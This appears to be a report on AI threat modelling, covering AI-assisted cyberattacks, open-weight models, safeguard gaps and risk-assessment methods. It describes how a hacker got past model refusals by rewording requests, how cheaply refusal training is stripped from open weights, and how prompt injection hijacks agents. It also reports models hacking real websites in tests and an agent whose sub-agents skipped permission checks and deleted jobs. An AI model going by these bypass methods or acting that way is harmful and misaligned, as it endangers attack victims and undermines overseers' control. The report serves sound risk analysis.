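Anthropic acknowledges the danger of AI producing large numbers of new exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). But it considers the risk greater across the whole operation, because AI lets attackers work faster, with fewer resources and against more targets. Much of an operation is dull work such as researching targets, adapting tools to an unfamiliar system and sorting through stolen data. A threat model centred on the discovery of a spectacular new flaw would miss most of this work.

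It also reports that being obscure or unusual no longer protects a system much, because AI helps attackers understand it quickly. Carlini and colleagues predicted in 2025 that cheaper AI would make such systems worth attacking. Anthropic's cases are consistent with that prediction, but they can't show how far attacks have shifted towards smaller targets.

The main limitation is that Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, which it states "aren't typical misuse". A pattern shared by these cases could be rare among attackers in general. The company also sees only what people do with its own models, and only what its detection systems and investigators catch. Careless attackers are probably easier to catch, so the report may not represent careful ones well.

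No one ran the same campaigns without AI for comparison. The claim that they would once have needed many skilled people is an informed judgement by Anthropic, which sells the models and presents its safeguards as part of the solution. The cases are good evidence that individuals can now run such operations, but much weaker evidence about how many do. Anthropic also cannot see people who connect the same public harnesses to a model on their own computers.

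## Models anyone can download

People who run a harness on their own computers also need a model they can download. Several companies publish such models. The best are mostly Chinese and trail the leading closed models by months rather than years. In 2026, a much-discussed closed model and a less dramatic open-weight one appeared within ten weeks of each other. Comparing the two is an unusually direct way to test whether planners neglect enabling developments.

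### What changes when the weights are public

A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so the developer can monitor requests, ban users, fix safeguards that someone has bypassed, and withdraw the model. AISI points out that releasing the weights gives up these options permanently, because copies spread to private systems that nobody monitors. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of doing so at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

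Attackers may not need to spend even that. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but others found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. In a test by SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse more often, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

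Releasing a model's weights also makes testing mistakes harder to correct. If a better harness or lower prices make a closed model more dangerous than its developer expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards. Pre-release tests of an open-weight model have to account for every harness and price that will be available for as long as people use the model.

Private use also lowers an attacker's risk of punishment. In the invented example of attack costs, each attempt still cost $51.28 after computing and labour became cheap, because the expected penalty was $50. If half of that penalty came from the risk of being caught through the provider's records, moving to a private model would cut the cost to $26.28. On the same assumptions about targets, that would nearly double the number worth attacking.

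Honest users also benefit from this permanence. A hospital that runs its own model can keep patient records on site, adapt the model to its work, and rely on it not to change. AISI counts these among the benefits of open weights, and some of its safety research depends on them.

### How far open-weight models lag

Most estimates of the lag use the same basic method. The analyst takes an open-weight model's score s on some test and finds T(s), the first day on which a closed model scored at least as well. On day t,

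lag = t − T(s)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

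Other estimates differ mainly in what they test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, including one based on its own general index of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar index for hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task would take a person. AISI used its short hacking tasks and its simulated company network.

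| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days (64 at release) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |

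A planner who used Raschka's three months in a threat model for cyberattacks would probably expect the danger too early. However, Barry's figure is for GLM-5.3 and predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Kimi did about as well as an Anthropic model from June. That puts the lag on long attacks at four to five months, and AISI judges that it has stayed about the same since July.

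Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly 4–6 months on tests with public data and 8–10 months on tests with private data. One likely reason is that developers can prepare models, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen.

Developers can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, but it is unclear how much of the progress this explains. Epoch AI mentions distillation and talent as two possible ways for Chinese and open-model companies to compete with the leaders. In a statement that SemiAnalysis quotes, Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. That training may or may not have used another model's outputs, but the gains show how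 much a developer can improve a model in two months without training a new base model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin as saying it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. On 16 June, ten weeks after the announcement, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2.

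Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that the second release, GLM-5.2, mattered more. Attackers who used closed models had to keep setting up fake accounts, and the provider logged everything they did. If somebody discovered them later, the logs could expose their methods and targets. Saxe thought this risk had limited criminals' use of AI agents since late 2025, when agents became much more capable. GLM-5.2 removed the risk, because a criminal could run the model privately on eight H200 data-centre chips and easily train it to accept any request. Saxe expected a black market in hosted models and harnesses to develop, like those for malware and stolen passwords.

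The argument doesn't require GLM-5.2 to match Mythos. Saxe holds that most cybercrime has no single bottleneck, so an agent that helps at every stage could change it more than one that excels at finding unknown flaws. Anthropic's investigations support this, since AI did much of the dull work in the attacks they describe. Fraudsters could also use a private model to keep up long, convincing conversations with their victims.

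In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published on the legal and security website Lawfare, Uren (2026) reached a similar conclusion without discussing GLM-5.2. His main example is a young man in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He carelessly edited his CV on the hijacked server he was attacking from, and his instructions to the models were often vague. The models flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he got what he wanted by using milder words and insisting that he had permission. Uren believes the same man could now use Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine. Uren concludes that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems, because they can't keep dangerous models away from criminals.

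This example supports Uren's advice about defence better than it supports concern about open weights, because the hacker succeeded with closed models and Uren cites no test of Qwen 3.6 on the same attacks. If closed models offer so little protection, losing that protection matters less than Saxe suggests. The two arguments are easiest to reconcile if logs deter careful attackers more than careless ones, which is plausible but hard to confirm because careful attackers are the hardest to count.

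GLM-5.2 was also clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. On AISI's simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence than results from its short tasks because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Vonk reports that in a test of taking full control of a program, Mythos Preview succeeded 6% of the time and GLM-5.2 never did.

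GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time on the same test. It also built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for the withheld Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By these measures, anyone could download a model close to Mythos Preview about five months after Anthropic announced it.

Defenders made some use of those months. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Anthropic has an interest in showing that its decision worked, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until people install the patch. Suppose that organisations patch a fifth of the remaining exposed systems each month. Then 51% (0.8³) would still be exposed after three months, and 33% (0.8⁵) after five. A longer lag therefore helps, but how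 much depends on how quickly people install patches.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers before users receive it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Victims only had to visit a web page for an attacker to read files on their computers. This was an experiment, and a real attacker would still have to attract visitors to the page.

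Open-weight models help defenders too. When Hugging Face investigated the breach involving OpenAI's models, safeguards prevented leading American models from helping, so the company used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai argues small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Z.ai has a product to promote, but the Hugging Face case shows that restrictions on closed models can hinder defenders.

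Saxe was right that attackers would soon have strong models to run in private. It is less clear that concern about Mythos distracted people from this. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it warned that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers who wouldn't deploy them safely, and it restricted the model to give defenders a head start. Anthropic acted because it expected other developers to catch up, although much of the public discussion treated Mythos as a single weapon that might fall into the wrong hands.

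### Evidence of misuse since June

Saxe thought attackers would probably begin to automate their work on a large scale in 2026. The public evidence for this is thin. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But open-source agents can also run on closed models, so the attack didn't necessarily involve an open-weight model.

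In September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that he saw good evidence of attackers using AI to write deceptive emails, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack. He had seen no increase in attacks through zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maker. His explanation is that criminals still make enough money from old, unrepaired flaws. If so, the skill that made Mythos famous matters less to ordinary criminals than cheap help with routine work, as Saxe argued.

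Lambert wrote in early autumn that little seemed to have changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. By 30 October, after a wave of critical flaw disclosures that people called "Black October", he was less confident. He still largely stood by his view, but now expected the software industry to go through an expensive period of adjustment. The disclosures show that people are finding more flaws, but they don't show that criminals are exploiting more of them.

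One weakness in Lambert's comparison is that defenders had almost five months to use Mythos to look for flaws and repair them before GLM-5.3 came out. A quiet September therefore doesn't show that a leak in April would have been harmless, and it may partly be the result of the restriction he was questioning.

The flat count of cyber incidents that Epoch found by October doesn't rule out a slow increase either. If criminals have moved to private models, no provider has logs of what they do, so investigators have to infer which model they used from what they leave behind. The Ethiopian hacker's methods became public because he left his files on a hijacked server. Published cases will probably continue to overrepresent attackers who use closed models or are careless.

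### Whether accounts of the near future leave these models out

Some writers on AI safety complain that well-known accounts of the near future ignore open-weight models. These accounts include *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI risks that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in January 2026.

*AI 2027* does include a strong open-weight model, so the complaint isn't literally true of it, but that model has little effect on the rest of the story. In the story's July 2027, American officials fear that terrorists could destroy civilisation if they obtained the weights of a newly released model. The officials are reassured that it runs only on the company's servers. If open-weight models lagged by about as much as they do today, one of similar ability would arrive within months, but the plot centres on the company and its Chinese rival and doesn't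 deal with that.

The complaint fits Amodei's essay better. According to its critics, it never mentions open models in nearly 20,000 words. Two of its main defences against AI-assisted biological weapons are training models to refuse and adding separate filters to block dangerous answers, and neither would stop someone who runs an altered model privately. The critics go too far in dismissing nearly all of its proposals for this reason. Amodei also calls for screening orders of synthetic DNA and for faster vaccine development, which would help whichever model an attacker used. His company discusses the spread of such abilities in its statements about Mythos and GLM-5.3, so it doesn't consistently overlook the issue.

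Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has replied to the critics that closed models will be so far ahead at the decisive time that whoever controls them can neutralise any threat from open ones. Closed models could gain such a lead even if open models stay the same number of months behind. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If AI research accelerated until the length doubled every month, the same lag would let closed models handle tasks 2^4.4, or about 21, times as long.

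So far the trend is in the other direction. In Mozilla's data, the length of tasks open-weight models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months. Kokotajlo's answer also doesn't cover the period before any such acceleration, when an open-weight model might already help with a serious attack that no closed model could yet prevent.

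## Connecting AI to organisations and their systems

A developer that keeps its best model on its own servers still has to let employees, customers and contractors use it, and many of them connect it to records, software and equipment. Each connection can change the risk without changing the model, so testing the model alone won't reveal the change in risk.

### What a connection changes

Suppose the hospital in the earlier examples uses an AI assistant to draft 1,000 messages to patients a day, and 1 in 10,000 drafts contains a dangerous mistake. Staff read every draft and catch 95% of these mistakes, so one reaches a patient about every 200 days. If the hospital lets the assistant send messages by itself, one reaches a patient about every 10 days, although the assistant makes mistakes no more often than before.

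Other connections affect how much damage a mistake or a break-in can do. If the hospital links the assistant to its pharmacy, a mistake can change a prescription. If an outside company maintains the link, the hospital also depends on how carefully that company chooses its staff. After a few years the hospital may have no clerks left who can do the work by hand, and an outage that once delayed some letters could force surgeons to cancel operations.

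Access also determines what an agent can do when it behaves badly. In July 2026, AISI ran several models on the same challenge 122 times, with their usual safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Without internet access, the models would have had to escape the test environment to reach those targets.

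AI models sometimes get access that nobody intended to give them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by thezvi, describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. A small test would almost certainly miss incidents this rare, about one in 47,000. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs.

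Developers pay some attention to this kind of risk. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic stated that the likelihood of sabotage by its models depends on how people use them as well as on what the models can do. It considered serious harm very unlikely if the models were unreliable at complex work and people reviewed everything closely, but highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight. But in the same report, Anthropic overlooked a large group of people who were already using its models.

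### Anthropic's human feedback platforms

One of the report's threat models was a vivid scenario in which an individual or small group with modest resources makes a known biological weapon with a model's help. Anthropic had put a lot of work into this scenario, including a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. Participants who could use Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%, though every plan contained critical failures.

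Anthropic's main protection was a set of classifiers, programs that check what users and models write and block dangerous answers. The company offered up to $45,000 for each new, general way of getting past them, and on average more than 100 hackers a month tried. It also paid firms to search criminal markets for leaked access keys.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers had not covered its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access in that time and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in its threat models.

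A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers flagged. This one fault disabled protections that should have backed each other up, as the cable fire at Browns Ferry did.

The public version of the February report listed who could use the models without the classifiers. Contractors were the largest group listed, except possibly for government users, whose number Anthropic did not limit.

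| Who could use models without the classifiers | Number of people | On the February list |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of a large life sciences company | Up to 10,000 | Yes |
| Users with US Secret or Top Secret clearance | No fixed limit | Yes |
| Other approved users | A few hundred | Yes |
| Contractors on human feedback platforms | About 50,000 | No |

In November 2025, halfway through the gap, Anthropic tightened its rules for large organisations so that it exempted employees individually rather than exempting a whole organisation at once. Meanwhile, hackers were competing for up to $45,000 to get past a barrier that did not apply to tens of thousands of contractors. Anthropic later acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

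A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how much such an omission can matter. Suppose 10 million people use models behind classifiers that let through 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and another 50,000 people use them with no classifiers. If dangerous requests are equally common in both groups, the smaller group gets five times as many dangerous answers. Making the classifiers ten times more effective would reduce the total by 15%, while extending them to the smaller group would reduce it by 83%. Dangerous requests may have been rarer among the contractors, since an attacker would have had to get hired and then discover that the classifiers were off.

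Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had written on the platforms during the gap. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

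Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes a weapon-maker would need help over a long period. thezvi objects that an attacker stuck on one problem might need only one good answer. The review is reassuring, but Anthropic's own staff and model carried it out. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the whole report but has not done so.

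Anthropic also corrected its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, from "very low but not negligible" to low. The company added that finding the gap made it more likely that similar undiscovered problems exist. It had already found another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, again without the biological classifiers. Anthropic shut off this access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

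Anthropic underestimated the risk because it assumed that a safeguard covered some people it didn't cover, so this isn't evidence that it worried too much about biological weapons. The mistake also can't be blamed on the vividness of the scenario, since Anthropic had considered other mundane routes, such as leaked keys. But its months of work on the classifiers' strength could not reveal that they were switched off elsewhere.

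### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The next day, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* that Eric Schiffer had warned the theft was a sign of many AI-driven attacks to come.

Binance's own account, published on 3 November, described a different role for AI. According to Slashdot's summary, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026), the attackers had spent months getting into the company's systems. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that they used a fake recruitment process, a tampered download for software developers and Binance's internal AI tools, which helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on its cryptocurrency wallets. Binance said it had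 replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October.

An expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* saw the theft as a sign of failures in how companies secure AI at work. The victim's AI tools may have been the only new element, because criminals used false job offers and tampered software long before they had language models. But the attackers might have done just as well with an ordinary administrative program that had the same access.

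The method also had precedents. By August, ai.rud.is reports, Anthropic had already seen attackers use a customer's own account or access key against that customer's systems, data or staff. The company had caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests together, because each looked harmless by itself.

A developer that tested whether its model could rob an exchange would have learned little about this danger, which depended on what Binance had allowed its tool to access. The theft may also fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. The loss was more than six times the definition's $1 billion threshold, but the definition covers crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and people seem to have directed this one throughout.

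### The outages of November 2026

Two weeks after the theft, a series of failures hit services that many people depend on. More than 450 million users of Microsoft 365 couldn't send or receive email, a communications fault grounded flights across the United States, Chase's banking services malfunctioned, and the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) crashed. In *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, McMillan (2026) describes people on social media worrying about cyberattacks and AI.

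The government said there was no indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that most appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. Suspicion of criminal involvement was understandable because hackers had recently broken into an unclassified CIA system.

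AI did contribute indirectly. As AI tools find more flaws, organisations hurry to repair them before attackers can use them, and a hurried repair can break the system. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the NSA and some banks blamed their outages on such repairs. Rushed repairs don't explain every failure. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official, told McMillan that the aviation agency's systems are "known to be ancient" and need an upgrade.

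The risk of an outage depends on the number of patches as well as the haste. Suppose a bank installs 200 patches a month, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a serious outage. It can expect an outage about every ten months. If AI raises the number of patches to 1,000 a month and haste doubles each patch's risk, the bank can expect one outage a month.

Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime if staff aren't careful, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*. Delaying a fix is also risky, because attackers can use AI to turn a published fix into a working exploit.

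Someone who asked only how attackers would use AI to find flaws would have missed this harm, which comes from defenders using AI to find them too. But one bad week is weak evidence that AI has made outages more common. Large systems failed before AI, and unrelated failures sometimes happen close together. A count of outages caused by faulty patches over several years would be much better evidence.

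### How much access agents have

The most specific figures here come from Anthropic, which is probably further along than most organisations. The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production software. The company says this has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Taking the model away would therefore slow much of its work.

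Oversight of this access is uneven. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems checks samples of what employees ask the models and what the models do in response. If it detects every incident in those samples, its chance of catching at least one of several incidents follows the earlier formula for repeated attacks, with the share of traffic it checks replacing an attack's chance of success.

The shares in this table are those that ai.rud.is gives for the period the August report covers, and the probabilities follow from the formula.

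| Internal traffic | Share checked | Chance of catching one of 10 incidents | Chance of catching one of 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions in common coding harnesses | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| Other requests that involve tools | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

The real chances are better than this for some traffic, because another system reads a larger share of the models' output, though not the requests. They are worse where there is no monitoring. In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has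 no record that could confirm this.

According to thezvi, the main threat model in the August report excludes honest mistakes, so it would not cover that accident. The February version included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The narrower definition may make the analysis of hostile behaviour clearer, but people who lose their work to a careless agent are harmed just as much as if the agent had been hostile.

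Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Because the incidents it had reported took place on other organisations' systems, it has also asked outside organisations to follow a set of security practices when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

A planner can't tell from these numbers how much access agents have in hospitals, banks or power companies. In February, Anthropic expected major governments and technology companies to use its model substantially, but acknowledged that it knew less about how they would use it than about its own use. The November outages give a rough idea of how much organisations depend on shared services. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, failed along with its email, so a company relying on Copilot as a backup would have lost both.

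### Whether this is ordinary security work

Security teams already know how to deal with most of these problems. They give each user only the access the job requires, check contractors, keep lists of their systems, and test patches before installing them. Binance responded to the theft in the usual way, rebuilding systems and withdrawing the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). Anthropic plans to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests, and ai.rud.is describes this reason as a standard argument for keeping records in any security programme. On this view, adding integration to AI threat models would only duplicate work that security teams do better.

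This is a good argument about the outages. A bank should test a patch the same way whether a person or an AI found the flaw, and it doesn't need a theory of AI risk to do so.

The argument is weaker for the feedback platforms, because the contractors were authorised users. During most of the gap they did the work that Anthropic's vendors had hired them for, without stealing data or breaking into anything. A conventional security audit could have approved their access. The access was dangerous only if a model's answers could help someone make a weapon, and that judgement comes from the biological threat model. The people rating the biological risk also needed to know which users the classifiers covered. Anthropic had expertise in both subjects, but its February assessment didn't bring these facts together.

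AI tools like Binance's also complicate the usual advice about limiting access, because an agent is more useful when it can reach many systems. Agents take instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic's August report considers whether someone could use prompt injection to hijack an agent that is exempt from the biological classifiers, and judges it extremely unlikely that this would provide meaningful help with a weapon. One reason is that thieves could make money by hijacking agents on a large scale for free computing, yet none are known to have built a significant operation of this kind.

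This is a sensible way to include an ordinary connection in a vivid threat model, but it shouldn't much reassure a company like Binance. A thief has to hijack many agents reliably to get free computing, but may need to hijack an agent only once to steal $6 billion.

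## Ways to include enabling developments in threat models

A threat model can include an AI model's price, the tools around it and the access people give it, and analysts have several methods for adding these facts. Engineers developed some of these methods for reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, and researchers are now adapting them to AI.

### Fault trees and event trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the harm and works backwards, asking what could cause it and then what could cause each of those causes. The analyst also notes whether several causes have to occur together or any one is enough. This gives engineers a list of the smallest combinations of failures that would produce the harm, so they know which to deal with first.

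An event tree starts with a triggering event and branches at each point where more than one outcome is possible. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases a model that can create convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

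An enabling development can change the probabilities on many branches at once, so an analyst who estimates each branch separately will miss part of its effect. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend not to account for such dependence.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) raises another objection. Engineers can calculate how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but nobody can break a neural network into parts with known failure rates. This objection applies less to price, tools and access, which are largely outside the network.

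### An event tree for one harm

Suppose the harm is that a computer failure forces a hospital to cancel operations for at least a day during the next year. One route to it is an AI-assisted attack by criminals with $10,000 to spend. This table gives invented inputs for that route.

| Input | Now | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Price: cost of one attempt (c) | $100 | $20 |
| Tools: chance that an attempt gets in (q) | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
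| Containment: chance that staff fail to stop the attack spreading (f) | 50% | 50% |
| Access: chance that it then reaches systems the surgeons need (a) | 20% | 40% |

With the earlier formula for repeated attempts in the square brackets, the chance of harm by this route is

P = [1 − (1 − q)^(10,000/c)] × f × a

With the current inputs, the criminals have a 9.5% chance of getting in, and P is 9.5% × 50% × 20%, or 0.95%. The next table updates the estimate after a year.

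| What changes | Chance of harm | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95% | none |
| Tools only | 1.8% | 1.9-fold |
| Access only | 1.9% | 2-fold |
| Price only | 3.9% | 4.1-fold |
| All three | 12.6% | 13-fold |

The fall in price has the largest effect by itself, but its effect wouldn't be the same every year. After all three changes, the criminals have a 63% chance of getting in. Another fivefold fall in price would raise this to 99% and the chance of harm to about 20%, only 1.6 times as high. At that point the hospital would gain much more from putting the surgeons' systems on a separate network, which could halve the risk.

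The staff can also use cheaper AI. If it reduced their chance of failing to contain an attack from 50% to 20%, the chance of harm after a year would be 5.1% instead of 12.6%. The risk would still be about five times what it was at the start.

The tree also needs a branch for everything else that could stop operations. Suppose the analyst gives this branch 1%, which makes the present total just under 2%. A colleague then asks for details, and the analyst lists a faulty security patch (1.5%), a failure at a supplier (1%), an AI agent deleting records it should never have had access to (0.5%) and anything still unlisted (0.5%). This raises the branch to about 3.5% and the total to about 4.4%, and the criminals' share of the risk falls from about half to about a fifth.

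As in the unpacking experiments, the estimate has risen although nothing about the hospital has changed. Records of why similar hospitals cancelled operations would help show whether the longer list corrected an oversight or inflated the estimate, at least for causes that are already common.

The list also shows that the branches are connected, because cheaper AI can lead to more patches as well as more attacks. If the analyst accounts for the lower price in the attack branch but leaves the faulty patch at 1.5%, the new total will be too low.

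### Starting from the system's features

Probabilistic risk assessment, long used in nuclear power and spaceflight, combines trees like these with estimates of likelihood and severity. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt it to AI by having analysts start from a list of the system's "aspects", including its capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances (the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act). The list also covers the parts of society that the system could affect.

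Analysts take one aspect of a system at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, and hold the other aspects fixed. They ask what harm would become possible, trace the steps that lead to it, and rate its likelihood and severity in broad bands. A workbook combines the results into a report card and records the assumptions.

An analyst who did this for the hospital's assistant would have to consider what the assistant could do with access to the pharmacy, even if nobody had imagined a scenario involving prescriptions. This addresses a weakness in current practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that many developers' frameworks focus on what models can do and tend to do, and cover affordances and the setting of use less systematically.

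The method gives up precision for breadth. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this on the grounds that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. But broad risk bands can hide the effect of an enabling development. If a band runs from 1% to 10%, a fall in price could raise the hospital's risk from 1.9% to 7.9% without changing its band on the report card.

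Changing one aspect at a time can also make each change look harmless, as cheaper computing did in the earlier example where labour stayed expensive. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore include a step for examining how aspects interact. That step could become very long, since 20 aspects make 190 pairs. Price is also awkward to include in a list of a system's features, because it can fall while the system stays the same.

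### Pathway models

A pathway model traces a risk from its source to the harm and marks where someone could intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models six risks this way. Its example of gradual loss of control follows the gradual disempowerment scenario, in which AI replaces workers. In its environmental example, data centres use more carbon-intensive energy year after year, and no single event triggers the harm.

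Pathway models can therefore represent diffuse harm, which is hard to fit into a tree whose branches are separate events. These examples are limited, though, because they give only one scenario for each risk and no probabilities. A planner can see that cheaper AI would speed up job losses, but not by how much.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to quantify scenarios. The analyst divides a scenario into parameters, such as the chance that a particular step succeeds. Experts then estimate most of the parameters at each of five levels of AI capability, which are represented by test tasks of increasing difficulty.

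*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applied this kind of method to nine cyberattack scenarios, each with a baseline that assumes little or no use of AI. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. The researchers also tried using language models as estimators, and one expert checked all of their figures for implausible ones.

With 30 parameters and five capability levels, each expert would have to make 150 estimates for one scenario and then reconsider them in a second round. The estimates depend on a model's test scores, so they don't change if its price falls but its scores stay the same. Adding five price levels would account for price but raise the number of estimates per scenario from 150 to 750.

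### Pricing imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using vivid scenarios to address overlooked risks. It starts from an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance, in which officials send insurers a detailed scenario and ask how much they would lose. In one scenario, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 in the morning, with a light wind from the south-west. Insurers can't work out the loss from past claims because no such attack has happened.

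Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that people have observed. They want to make imagination move faster than events, in repeated rounds:

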